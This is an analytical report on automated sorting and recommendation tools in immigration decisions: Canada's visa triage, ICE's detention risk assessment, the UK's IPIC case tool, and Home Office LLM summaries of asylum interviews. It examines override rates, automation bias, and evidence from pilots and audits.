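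A gap in waiting times between routine and complex applications does not show which side is right. If the wait for routine applications falls from 12 months to six while the wait for complex ones stays at 12, the gap grows but nobody waits longer than before. If the wait for complex applications rises to 15 months, the tool might be contributing to the delay, but so might staff shortages or a rise in applications. IRCC reported that more than 63,500 spousal applications sorted by the tool had reached a final decision by October 2023. This count does not show how many applications officers would have completed without the tool.

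### A day without easy cases

IRCC says that automation leaves officers more time for complex work. This may be a good use of their skills, but it also lowers the number of applications they should be expected to decide in a day. Under the Croydon targets, an officer who spent half her day on green applications and half on red ones would decide about 38. If she spent the whole day on red ones, she would decide about 23, or 40% fewer, while working just as hard. A manager who kept the old target would be asking her to rush.

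The change in Canada is smaller than this example suggests, because officers still check the admissibility of routine applicants. But they lose many of the easy eligibility assessments, which may have given them a break between difficult ones. Their work may therefore become more demanding even if their job titles stay the same. In the work-permit assessment, IRCC answered "No" when asked whether the project would have major impacts on the number or roles of staff, but it also said the tool would free officers to focus on other cases.

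Easy cases are also useful for training. New officers in Croydon started with green applications, and a colleague checked all their decisions until they were competent. They gradually moved on to amber and red ones. In Sheffield, junior staff handled the green and amber student and work applications, while more senior officers received the red ones. If a tool removes the easy eligibility decisions, trainees have fewer easy cases to learn from. IRCC could give them some of the routine applications it sends for full review, but trainees' decisions would be a weaker check on the tool.

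An officer's sense of a typical applicant may change too. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 should be refused. If the tool correctly approves the eligibility of 500, all 200 refusals will be among the other 500. Officers who used to find grounds for refusal in one in five applications will now find them in two in five. In the face-matching experiments, people missed more impostors when impostors were rare. Visa officers who see problems more often may become better at spotting them, or they may start to suspect applicants whose files are merely unusual. These are possible effects, not findings about Canadian officers. IRCC could look for them by tracking refusal rates for similar applications over time.

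### Whether hiding the reasons prevents deference

The Canadian approach does not show officers the tool's reasons, so they cannot copy them. It also avoids the word "risk" and does not attach a red label to an application. But an officer can still infer from a visitor application that arrives for an admissibility check alone that the tool has approved its eligibility, and from one that arrives for full review that it probably has not.

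IRCC trains officers to understand that an application the tool did not approve should not necessarily be refused. For spousal applications, it gives innocent reasons for manual review, such as missing information, unfamiliar foreign documents or dependent children. For related applications to extend a visit, it says officers approve most non-routine cases.

Still, being sorted into full review can indicate higher risk even when most complex applications deserve approval. In the example above, applications that need full review are twice as likely to deserve refusal as applications in general, because the rules select the files officers are most likely to approve and leave the rest for full review. An officer who noticed this pattern would be right about the group, but she could treat an individual unfairly by counting the same fact twice. If the tool sent an application to full review because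 the person had rarely travelled, the officer might see the limited travel history and then treat the need for full review as a second reason for doubt.

Officers find it harder to ignore the sorting when the tool hides its reasons. An officer who knew that an application needed full review because of an unusual marriage certificate could check the certificate and ignore the sorting. Without the reason, she knows only that the tool chose the application for full review. Telling her to ignore this may not be enough. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians given a similar instruction still missed more needed treatments when the system withheld predictions.

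Hiding the reasons therefore probably reduces some kinds of deference but cannot prevent all of it. Other differences from the British tool may matter more. British officers saw a colour-coded risk rating, had a different time allowance for each colour, and needed extra approval if they disagreed with the rating. Canadian officers receive no automated recommendation to refuse.

IRCC separates officers further from a fraud-detection tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which finds patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud. The department uses these patterns to choose applications for extra verification but does not show the tool's results directly to the officers who decide those applications. An officer might still become suspicious if she can see that someone has requested extra verification.

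IRCC already sends some routine applications for full review, and it could use them to test how sorting affects officers' decisions. It could tell one randomly chosen group of officers that the tool had classified these applications as routine, and give another group similar applications without that information. If the first group refused 2% and the second 6%, the sorting would be influencing decisions. Experienced officers would then need to review the files, without knowing how the tool had sorted them, to determine which group was more accurate.

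### What applicants can find out

Applicants know even less about the sorting than officers do. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration and used software to group them by subject. Three of the 42 groups, with about 5% of the posts, were specifically about visitor visas. The researchers read those posts closely and compared them with the government's account of the tool.

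In the posts, people try to work out the rules from one another's results. One person wrote that Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The officer had found the friend's finances insufficient, although he had reported having C$1,500 for the stay. Others asked how much money they should show, whether an American visa would speed up their application, or whether they should apply with their families. One pregnant woman wanted her parents to visit before the birth and worried that another refusal would harm their future chances.

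The refusal letter gave the friend a reason but not the amount of money that would have been enough, and he could not tell whether triage had affected the result. Das and colleagues found that the impact assessment gave little detail about the features the tool used or how sorting affected processing, and that only nine of its 65 questions about risk asked for a long written answer. The assessment rated the tool's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department justified the lower rating partly on the grounds that the tool only sorts applications and makes positive findings. An applicant who misses a family event because of a delay may disagree with that rating, but the posts cannot show whether the tool caused any particular delay.

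The study also cannot show how common these experiences are, since people who were refused or waited a long time have more reason to post. It does show that publishing an assessment of a tool is different from explaining a decision to the person affected.

Refused applicants receive written reasons and can go to court or ask IRCC to reconsider. But immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media they have no formal way to challenge how the tool classified them. The records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a role. Moayyed said she had seen mentions of risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. The sorting may rarely influence officers, or they may not record its influence.

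## Recommendations on immigration detention and removal

Some tools recommend action against a person, whereas Canada's visa tool cannot recommend a refusal. The Risk Classification Assessment, which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses after an arrest, can recommend detention. The British Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) suggests the next step in a person's case, which may be removal from the country. Officials can reject either tool's recommendation, but they are supposed to explain why in writing.

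### How ICE assesses someone it has arrested

ICE adopted the assessment partly to detain fewer people. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018) traces the assessment to a 2009 ICE study, the Schriro Report. It was meant to help ICE identify people with a "propensity for violence" and make more use of alternatives to detention for others. ICE adapted the tool from the criminal justice system, where similar assessments had reduced pretrial detention, and was using it nationwide by January 2013.

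An officer completes the assessment in ICE's case-tracking database when ICE first detains someone, or within five days. The assessment has 178 fields, according to *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a review by the inspector general of ICE's parent department, DHS. Twenty fields concern danger to the public, such as the person's most serious conviction. Another 27 concern the risk of flight, including past immigration violations and ties to the community. The officer also records 31 items about special vulnerabilities, such as pregnancy, serious illness or past torture, and five about whether the law requires detention.

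The tool rates the person's danger and flight risk, then recommends that ICE detain the person without bond, detain them but allow release on bond (money paid to guarantee that they will appear in court), or release them under supervision. It also suggests a bond amount, a security level for detention or a level of supervision. At least two levels of reviewers then examine the case. The tool makes no recommendation in some complex cases, such as those of a dangerous person with a serious medical condition or someone with a minor conviction and weak community ties. In these cases, a supervisor decides.

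### What the questions cost

The inspectors visited eight sites, conducted more than 100 interviews and examined the database. They found that the assessment added 15 to 30 minutes to each processing interview. ICE made 228,095 decisions with the tool between 30 July 2012 and the end of 2013, so the interviews alone may have taken 57,000 to 114,000 extra hours. The assessment and its reviews together could add several hours to a person's processing.

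Busy offices could postpone the formal assessment for up to five days to avoid holding people overnight. But officers still had to decide what to do with each person in the meantime, so they made an informal assessment first and did the formal one later.

Officers also had to ask questions that seemed unlikely to affect the decision. For example, they had to ask every question about the terms of custody even when someone was too ill to detain. ICE disputed the inspectors' examples but agreed to look for efficiencies. In August 2013, it had already made the detention decision automatic in expedited removal, a fast-track form of deportation, so that field offices could skip the usual submission and approval.

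The vulnerability questions covered mental illness and sexual violence, but the officers asking them might have no medical training and could not offer privacy. If a detainee kept quiet, the system would show no special vulnerability, and the officer might see nothing to contradict this. DHS OIG recommended that medical staff or trained officers ask the medical questions in private when ICE carried out the assessment at a detention facility.

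The inspectors called the tool "time consuming, resource intensive, and not effective" for release decisions. Their evidence on time is stronger than their evidence on effectiveness. They showed that the tool's recommendations fitted badly with officers' options. For example, it generally recommended a bond for higher-risk releases, while ICE encouraged its offices to combine a bond with GPS monitoring. It also did not account for whether the monitoring programme had money for new participants. But ICE did not evaluate how many of the people the tool recommended for release later absconded, so nobody could say how well it predicted who would abscond.

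### Which recommendations officers rejected

The inspectors' figures show what happened after each recommendation.

| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Detained without bond | Detained, eligible for bond | Released under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Detain, eligible for bond | 64,892 | 66.2% | 27.6% | 6.2% |
| Release under supervision | 1,558 | 16.2% | 17.1% | 66.7% |
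| No recommendation | 41,971 | 41.9% | 28.6% | 29.5% |

ICE departed from the tool's recommendation in 49,861 cases. DHS OIG reports this as an override rate of 21.9%, but that calculation includes cases in which the tool made no recommendation. Without those cases, the rate is 26.8%.

About 87% of the overrides were harsher than the recommendation. ICE followed 98% of the recommendations to detain without bond but only 28% of those to allow bond. In two-thirds of the cases where the tool recommended allowing bond, ICE detained the person without bond instead. The tool recommended release for fewer than 1% of people, and ICE detained a third of them anyway. Most of the people ICE released had received no recommendation from the tool.

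Officers rejected a quarter of recommendations but almost never the most severe one. An overall override rate would hide this pattern and could make officers seem independent. The pattern could reflect selective adherence, with officers following the tool mainly when it supported detention. However, the table records only final decisions, so it does not show whether the officer or a supervisor overrode a recommendation.

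The law may account for some of the overrides. The American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can’t Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015) notes that ICE still detained 80% of the people it arrested in the 2013 fiscal year, and blames laws that require detention regardless of risk. An officer would be right to reject a bond recommendation because of such a law. But the assessment had fields for mandatory detention, so the tool should have recognised many of these cases. The counts do not show how many of the 42,957 people detained without bond against the tool's recommendation had a legal bar that it had missed.

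### Changing the tool to match the decisions

ICE responded to the overrides by comparing the tool's recommendations with final decisions for every category of crime and every flight-risk factor, and by asking field offices for their views. It then changed the process in August 2013 and January 2014, including the scoring and the rules that turned scores into recommendations. From January to August 2014, the override rate was 7.6%. ICE said the changes had caused the fall and had brought the recommendations closer to its enforcement priorities. It added that some overrides were desirable because supervisors needed to keep their discretion.

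The override rate can fall without the recommendations becoming more accurate. Suppose ICE had stopped the tool from recommending bond and made it recommend detention without bond in all 64,892 of those cases. If every final decision had stayed the same, the override rate would have fallen from 21.9% to 10.9%.

The published figures do not show whether ICE adjusted the tool to match officers' decisions. But most overrides had been towards harsher treatment, so a tool adjusted in this way would probably recommend harsher treatment more often. DHS OIG made the related criticism that ICE's measures focused on whether recommendations matched "the decisions officers would already make". The inspectors suggested tracking outcomes instead, such as how often judges offered bond to people ICE had decided not to release. ICE replied that it had not designed the tool to predict judges' rulings or whether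 detainees could afford bond. That reply is fair for those two measures but less convincing for absconding, which a flight-risk rating is supposed to assess.

ICE's experience is good evidence that officers who disagree with a tool can lead an agency to change it. ICE itself described this process, and the override rate fell afterwards. The officers' decisions were probably not the only reason for the change, since ICE also wanted the tool to reflect its priorities. The automatic detentions in expedited removal may also have lowered the override rate by adding decisions that officers had little chance to dispute.

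Whether such changes are an improvement depends on why the officers disagreed. ICE was right to learn from them if they kept noticing a danger that the scoring underrated, but if they were detaining people out of habit or fear of blame, the revised tool would reproduce their errors. ICE could have tested this by tracking people released against a recommendation to detain and comparing how many appeared in court with the number the tool would have predicted.

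In 2017 ICE went further and removed the tool's ability to recommend release. An officer can no longer release someone by agreeing with the tool, only by overriding it or in cases where it makes no recommendation. Civil-liberties lawyers later challenged ICE's detention practices in *Velesaca v. Decker*, and in March 2020 a federal judge ordered its New York office to stop denying release without assessing each person individually.

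ICE still used the tool heavily several years later. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, summarises an inspector general's audit of the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. The tool recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or about 3.5%. The tool had rated nearly all of them as a high flight risk and 328 as a high risk to public safety. In a sample of 266 of these releases, 190 records (71%) lacked sufficient justification. The auditors blamed weak oversight and recommended a formal policy on when to use the tool and how to justify departures from its recommendations. They have since closed that recommendation.

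A poorly explained release was not necessarily a mistake, since the supervisor may have had a sound reason and written little down. These figures also cover only decisions to release someone against the tool's advice. If auditors examine only those decisions, an officer may conclude that she will have to defend them, but not decisions to detain someone the tool recommended releasing.

### Choosing the next case in Britain

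IPIC helps officials choose which cases to work on. The Home Office told Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, that the tool would leave staff more time for casework by reducing the time they spend searching for the next suitable action or record. Each of its "business rules" selects records that meet certain conditions and recommends an action for an official to consider. For example, a hypothetical rule might select people who have lost their final appeal, have a valid passport on file and have no other application pending, and recommend that an official consider arranging their return.

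This kind of help could save time without shortening the review of each case. If an official used to spend 10 minutes finding a suitable file and 20 minutes examining it, the tool could save a third of her time by removing the search. But the rules also affect which cases reach her, so she may never notice a person they wrongly leave out.

Much of what is publicly known about the tool comes from the campaign group Privacy International, which spent a year making freedom-of-information requests and then complained to the regulator. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that training materials mention recommendations about returns, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit apply to stay. The tool uses information about people's detention, their health and vulnerabilities, and the GPS tags some must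 wear.

The Home Office refused to list the decisions and actions that the tool can recommend, arguing that migrants could use the list to "game" the system with false information. Privacy International replied that a general description of the recommendations would not reveal how the tool produces them. This reply is persuasive for broad categories, because knowing that a tool makes recommendations about bail does not tell anyone which answer would lead to lighter conditions.

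The government's main defence is that an official reviews every recommendation. It also says the tool makes the work more efficient by helping caseworkers prioritise. Eastern Eye (2024) reports that the tool has been in use since 2019–20 and suggests enforcement actions for children as well as adults.

An official reviewing a recommendation can catch an error only if she has something to compare it with. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which records gave people the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Suppose a record wrongly says that a woman's permission to stay has expired, and the tool recommends her removal. An official who opens the same record will find that it supports the recommendation, so accepting the recommendation would not be automation bias. To discover the mistake, the official would need a document from the woman or a record from another system.

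### Writing a reason only for a rejection

The documents that Privacy International obtained show that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The group argues that this gives officials with demanding targets and a backlog of cases a reason to accept recommendations uncritically.

For example, suppose an official works eight hours a day and has a target of 30 recommendations. She takes 14 minutes to review each one and another 12 to explain a rejection. If five of the 30 are wrong, she can reject all five and finish on time. If ten are wrong, she needs nine hours to reject them all. She can stop after eight hours with about 27 cases done, or meet the target by accepting five recommendations she knows are wrong.

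If she accepts them, her agreement rate for the day will be 25 out of 30, or 83%. She will have written nothing about the cases she accepted, so a manager will be unable to tell the five bad decisions from the others. More training in spotting the tool's errors would not help her, because she has already spotted them. Over time she may also check less carefully, since every error she finds adds 12 minutes to her work.

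Requiring a short reason for every decision would remove the difference in time between accepting and rejecting a recommendation. If the official spent two minutes explaining each of the 30 decisions, the work would take eight hours however many recommendations she rejected. But she might paste in the same sentence each time. Managers could instead ask for a full explanation of a random sample of acceptances, which would take less time and make it harder to approve everything without thinking.

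The documents also indicate that officials have longer to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one. Privacy International considers this another push towards acceptance, but it could also lead unsure officials to reject recommendations so that they have longer to reconsider. The clearer harm is to people affected by a wrongly accepted recommendation, because officials have less time to correct the mistake.

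Paperwork could therefore plausibly lead an official to defer to a tool they don't trust at all, but the evidence that this happens at the Home Office is weak. Privacy International establishes that the rule exists but doesn't report how often officials accept the tool's recommendations. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues provides better evidence, because participants missed more of the AI's errors when rejecting a suggestion meant extra work. But the participants were online workers, and their extra task was to find a number rather than defend a judgement.

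ICE's experience shows that the effect has limits. ICE told the inspectors that overrides required a written justification, yet its staff had rejected 72% of the recommendations to allow bond. Supervisors already reviewed ICE's cases, so an override may have added little work. Officers may also have felt strongly enough about detention to write the justification anyway. In the later audit, most of the sampled releases lacked a sufficient justification, so officers may have done less extra work than the rule required. Unequal paperwork probably matters most when an official has doubts but no firm view, or when she is short of time.

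The Home Office could test whether having to explain rejections makes officials more likely to accept wrong recommendations. For a few months, it could ask some randomly chosen officials to write an explanation only when they reject a recommendation, and others to explain every decision briefly. Experienced colleagues would then review a sample of both groups' cases without seeing the recommendations. If the first group accepted more wrong recommendations, the extra paperwork for rejections would be the likely cause.

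It is sensible to ask officials to explain rejections, because the Home Office can use the explanations to identify rules that produce bad recommendations. ICE used its officers' disagreements in a similar way when it revised its scoring. But this works only if officials record their disagreement. When they accept bad recommendations to save time, an agency learns least about the tool's faults from its busiest offices, and it may take the low number of rejections there as a sign that the rules work well.

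Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes a formal challenge that the group filed with the regulator on 18 August 2025. The challenge concerns the large-scale use of migrants' personal data in two tools, IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool.

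## AI summaries and policy search in British asylum decisions

The Home Office also gives its asylum caseworkers two tools that use a large language model, a type of AI that generates text. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Neither tool recommends granting or refusing a claim, but both can affect the decision, because a caseworker who relies on the generated text may never see a fact it leaves out.

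### A summary and a search assistant

Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The summarisation tool shortens a transcript to help the caseworker understand the claim, or remember it if weeks have passed since the interview. If an applicant describes two arrests and a recent threat to his brother, a summary that mentions only the arrests will read as smoothly as a complete one, although the threat may be the best evidence that he is still in danger.

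The search tool works like a chatbot. A caseworker might ask it whether people in a certain country can escape a gang by moving to another city. The tool finds relevant passages in the Home Office's country policy notes and research responses, then summarises them. The summary might be right that most people can move safely but leave out an exception for single women without relatives in the new city.

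The search tool gives references, and caseworkers are supposed to open the full document, where they could find that exception. The summaries in the pilot had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple, though they said they could reconsider this later. A caseworker who doubted a sentence in a summary therefore had to search the transcript for its source.

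The Home Office has not named the model behind the tools. Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights group that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026). The group stresses that both tools write new text instead of retrieving existing passages. Johari (2026) makes the same point about the summaries, which reconstruct the applicant's account without marking where they depart from it.

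### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool separately in two of its decision-making units. In each pilot, some caseworkers used the tool and others worked without it.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
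| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Interviews | 11 | 10 |

Caseworkers saved the 23 minutes when reviewing the transcript. They said the summary refreshed their memory and showed them the basis of the claim, though some saved little time because it had no references. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while caseworkers wrote the decision. The two tools' savings come from different units, so they don't show that a caseworker with both tools would save an hour.

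Staff reviewed a sample of decisions from each group to assess quality. Similar proportions were satisfactory with and without the tools, and the Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to affect quality. It did not publish the sample sizes or the proportions. If, for example, reviewers had checked 30 decisions in each group and approved 18 made without a tool and 15 made with one, chance could easily explain the difference, but so could a real decline in quality.

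In the survey about summaries, 77% of respondents said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, and 65% wanted to continue using them. Only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the survey, it represents six people.

Users of the search tool said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. In the survey, 79% were confident that its answers accurately reflected the country notes and 5% were not. Yet only 54% said they would continue using it, surprisingly few for a tool that supposedly saved them more than half an hour per case. Some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly. Three-quarters wanted improvements such as more sources, but the Home Office said it had limited the tool's functions partly to prevent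 over-reliance.

The time savings are also uncertain. The Home Office chose available units rather than a representative sample of the service, and it did not report assigning caseworkers to groups at random. Caseworkers logged their own times, and those who knew they were testing a time-saving tool may have underestimated how long they took. In the summary pilot, caseworkers logged only about three cases each per eight-week phase, so a few unusually long transcripts in the smaller comparison group could have affected the average.

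The logs also don't show that caseworkers used the time they saved to complete more cases. In the search pilot, the comparison group logged about seven cases per person and the group with the tool about five. Some caseworkers may have logged cases less diligently than others, so the difference is not good evidence that the tool slowed anyone down. The Home Office said it would need a larger sample and the full cost of deployment to judge whether either tool was worth the money.

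### The faulty summaries that caseworkers never saw

Technical specialists, who advise caseworkers and check their decisions, reviewed every summary before caseworkers used it in the pilot. They found that 9% were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office removed those summaries, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

This protected the applicants, but caseworkers saw only summaries that a specialist had already approved, so the pilot could not test whether they catch faulty ones. The finding that decision quality did not change therefore applies to summaries that an expert has already checked, and provides little evidence about what happens when a caseworker is the first person to read one.

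The 23-minute saving also excludes the time specialists spent checking the summaries. If a specialist needed 25 minutes to compare a summary with the transcript, the pilot would have used more staff time than it saved. The Home Office could skip this check in live use, but caseworkers would then have to find the errors themselves.

The evaluators looked for over-reliance by asking caseworkers about it. None of the 11 people they interviewed about the summaries felt that these had influenced their decisions or could do so, since the tool did not replace any stage of the process. But people may not use a tool the way they say they do, as with the radiologists in Romeo and Conti's review. The caseworkers also spent almost a third less time on transcripts, so the summaries had evidently changed how they read the evidence, whether or not this changed any decisions.

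The Home Office could have run a more direct test with the rejected summaries. Using closed cases, it could have given some caseworkers the full transcript with a faulty summary, and others the transcript alone. Comparing their draft decisions would have shown how often a faulty summary led to a wrong decision.

### How much checking the saving allows

If 23 minutes is 32% of the original time, caseworkers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary and about 49 with one. Any extra checking reduces this 23-minute saving. The table adds the time for different kinds of checking to the pilot's figures, assuming that a summary contains 20 facts and takes five minutes to read.

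| How the caseworker checks | Total time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| As in the pilot | 49 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Also looks up 20 facts, at 30 seconds each | 59 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Also looks up 20 facts, at 70 seconds each | 72 minutes | None |
| Reads the transcript as slowly as before, plus the summary | 77 minutes | Minus 5 minutes |

References to the transcript could cut the time from 70 seconds to 30, so they might preserve much of the saving. But they help only with facts in the summary. To find an important fact the summary left out, the caseworker has to read the transcript or remember the interview.

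In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), the writer Sam Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

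A caseworker who already knows the outline of a claim may read a rambling transcript faster without missing anything. For a 50-page transcript, the pilot's figures imply a fall from about 86 seconds a page to 59, or less if we count the time spent reading the summary. Some caseworkers could read carefully at that speed, especially if they had conducted the interview. But they also learn from the summary what to look for, and may skim pages that seem irrelevant to it.

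Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, say that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' outputs against the source material. A caseworker could therefore read every page of the evidence, as the minister requires, without checking the summary against it. The Home Office's routine quality checks assess whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but Illingworth reports that they do not cover the summary itself.

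Open Rights Group commissioned a legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the lawyers warned of "a significant risk" that caseworkers who rely on summaries instead of reviewing the underlying evidence in full will overlook something relevant. The law requires caseworkers to consider all relevant evidence, so such an omission could make the decision unlawful even if the caseworker acted in good faith.

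The lawyers also concluded that the Home Office was probably acting unlawfully because it had not followed the government's guidance on AI or met its domestic and international obligations. They said it might also be breaching data protection law if applicants can't correct inaccurate summaries. Their opinion is advice to a group that opposes the tools, not a court ruling. Their argument about overlooked evidence depends on how caseworkers use the summaries, which the pilots did not establish.

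### Targets, turnover and other chatbots

Caseworkers were already short of time before the summaries went live. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports the borders inspectorate's findings from June to December 2025. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. The search tool's national rollout finished that month, but Tuckett does not link it to the higher targets.

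In the inspectorate's survey of 252 caseworkers, 86% disagreed that the targets were at the right level, and half said they did not regularly meet them. When asked what senior managers prioritised, 84% chose the quantity of their work and 2% its quality, though senior managers told inspectors that both were equally important. A caseworker who expects managers to notice a missed target has little reason to spend 20 minutes looking for a possible omission in an AI output, but the survey cannot show how well caseworkers check these outputs.

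High turnover adds to the problem. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, typically after about 11 months, an annual turnover rate of 42.2%. The Home Office replied that turnover had been higher in 2021. New caseworkers may benefit most from a summary, but they are probably also less likely to notice what it lacks. Someone who has decided a hundred claims from one country may be more likely than someone on her fifth to wonder why a summary does not mention military service.

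A caseworker who conducted the interview can compare the summary with her memory. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the same person interviews the applicant and decides the claim. The comparison is a useful protection against omissions if the decision follows soon after the interview, but a weaker one if months pass or the interviewer resigns and a colleague takes over.

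Checking the transcript also can't recover facts that the interview didn't cover. Inspectors found files in which caseworkers had asked applicants to keep their answers short or had not explored important facts. Most caseworkers in the survey thought the two-hour target for interviews was too short. An accurate summary of a poor interview may still lack the evidence the caseworker needs.

Tuckett's findings also weaken the pilots' evidence on quality. Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62%, and they could not reconcile the figures. Senior caseworkers who reviewed the specialists' quality checks on decisions rated only 38% satisfactory. The pilots relied on the same quality-assurance system. If its scores are unreliable, similar scores in two groups are weak evidence that a tool did no harm.

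Inspectors found that the search tool varied in effectiveness and reliability. By early August 2025, 95 of the 252 caseworkers had used it, six had used the summarisation tool and 142 had used no AI tool. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on the AI tools' accuracy, 52% agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. Opinions on productivity were less favourable, with 40% agreeing that the tools had helped and 28% disagreeing. These questions covered all AI tools together, and some respondents must have answered without having used any, so the answers are only a rough guide to views of the search tool.

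Managers said that many staff were unaware of the search tool because its rollout had clashed with that of Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant. The Home Office does not permit caseworkers to use Copilot for asylum interviews or decisions. Inspectors nevertheless found evidence that staff had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these incidents.

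The inspectorate did not report how often this happened. In its survey, 38 caseworkers said they had used other AI tools in interviews or decisions, but the published results do not name the tools. Time pressure makes these tools attractive, and banning them does not remove it. Unapproved use is harder to supervise than use of the search tool, where the Home Office logs users' questions. If a caseworker pastes a chatbot's paragraph about a country into a refusal letter, a reviewer may have no record of where it came from.

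### The summaries in live use

The summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to Norris. Experts checked every summary in the pilot, but caseworkers now receive summaries without that check, and Home Office specialists check a sample instead. They checked 203 summaries between April and July, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The published accounts do not explain what happened to the other 19.

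Open Rights Group's investigation drew on written answers, two ministerial letters and freedom-of-information replies. Illingworth traces the figures on failures to a freedom-of-information reply about quality checks after the rollout. He also quotes the Home Office's definition of a failure, under which a summary fails if specialists judge it not useful for getting oriented in the case or score it 2 or below for consistency. Illingworth takes "consistency" to mean factual consistency.

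The 22% is therefore not an ordinary error rate, because an accurate summary can fail for not being useful and a summary that omits an important fact can pass. Specialists score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot by itself make a summary fail. Some omissions probably do count, since a specialist might call a summary useless because of a serious one.

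The Home Office reviews a summary a second time if it fails the first review or someone flags it. Of the 56 summaries reviewed again, 30 failed. If those 56 included all 45 that failed the first review, at least 15 of the 45 did not fail the second. This could mean that specialists often disagree about the same summary, or that the second review uses a different test. If specialists can't agree on whether a summary is usable, caseworkers who also have a claim to decide will probably find it hard to judge too.

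The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's conclusion that 22% of the sampled summaries failed the first review and 15% (30 of all 203) failed the second, well above the pilot's 9%. Specialists in the pilot removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete, which is a different test, so the comparison does not prove that the tool got worse. But it gives no reason to think that live summaries are safer than those in the pilot, and caseworkers now see the bad summaries.

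Open Rights Group also criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage is based on about 70,000 cases over four months, at an average of 17,515 a month. The actual number of summaries may be much lower, because the tool ran for only a few days in April and the monthly figure counts cases, not summaries. For comparison, the backlog of claims awaiting a first decision had fallen below 50,000 in November 2025.

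The small share matters less than how the specialists chose their sample. If they picked 203 summaries at random, the failure rate for all summaries at the first review would probably be between 17% and 28%, whether the total was 10,000 or 70,000. If they concentrated on difficult cases, the true rate could be lower. Testing whether the tool fails more often for some nationalities or types of claim would require a larger sample. The pilot was also too small to test this properly.

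Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If they had used only 10,000 summaries and 15% were faulty, there would have been 1,500 to report. Caseworkers may have noticed other faults and relied on the transcript without reporting them, since reporting takes time and does not help them finish the case. The low number therefore does not show that they followed the other faulty summaries, and the Home Office cannot use it to estimate how many faults they notice.

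Applicants cannot easily find the errors either. Norris confirmed that the Home Office does not tell them about the tools used in their cases. They can correct their interview record but cannot see the summary. The applicant is often the only other person who would know immediately that a summary had confused two arrests or omitted a threat. Showing applicants the summary would take time, and many would need it translated, but it would give the Home Office a check that does not depend on the caseworker.

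Open Rights Group questions whether the tools have made asylum work more efficient. It calculates that the average number of first decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staff losses, a smaller backlog or a different mix of cases could explain much of this. If a case takes six hours of a caseworker's time, saving 23 minutes reduces that time by about 6%, an effect that larger changes elsewhere could easily hide. The national figures don't show that the tools slow caseworkers down, but they also don't support the claim that the pilots' savings have led to faster decisions.

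### The Home Office's replies and promised evaluation

The Home Office says that the tools only assist trained staff, who make every decision. Norris defended the evidence for the tools by citing the pilots' results and saying that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the evaluation methods. The pilots still had limits, which the Home Office listed when it published the results.

Norris said that all staff had to complete a general course called "AI for all" in 2025 and that caseworkers had comprehensive training on the search tool before its rollout. He also said that the tool had no standard operating procedure setting out how caseworkers should use it. Without one, a caseworker may know that she must open the country note but not whether to read all of it or only the passage the tool cites.

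In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing the search tool and that the Home Office planned further evaluations of the summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing of the search tool had ended. Country notes change as conditions change, so answers that were accurate during testing may become inaccurate.

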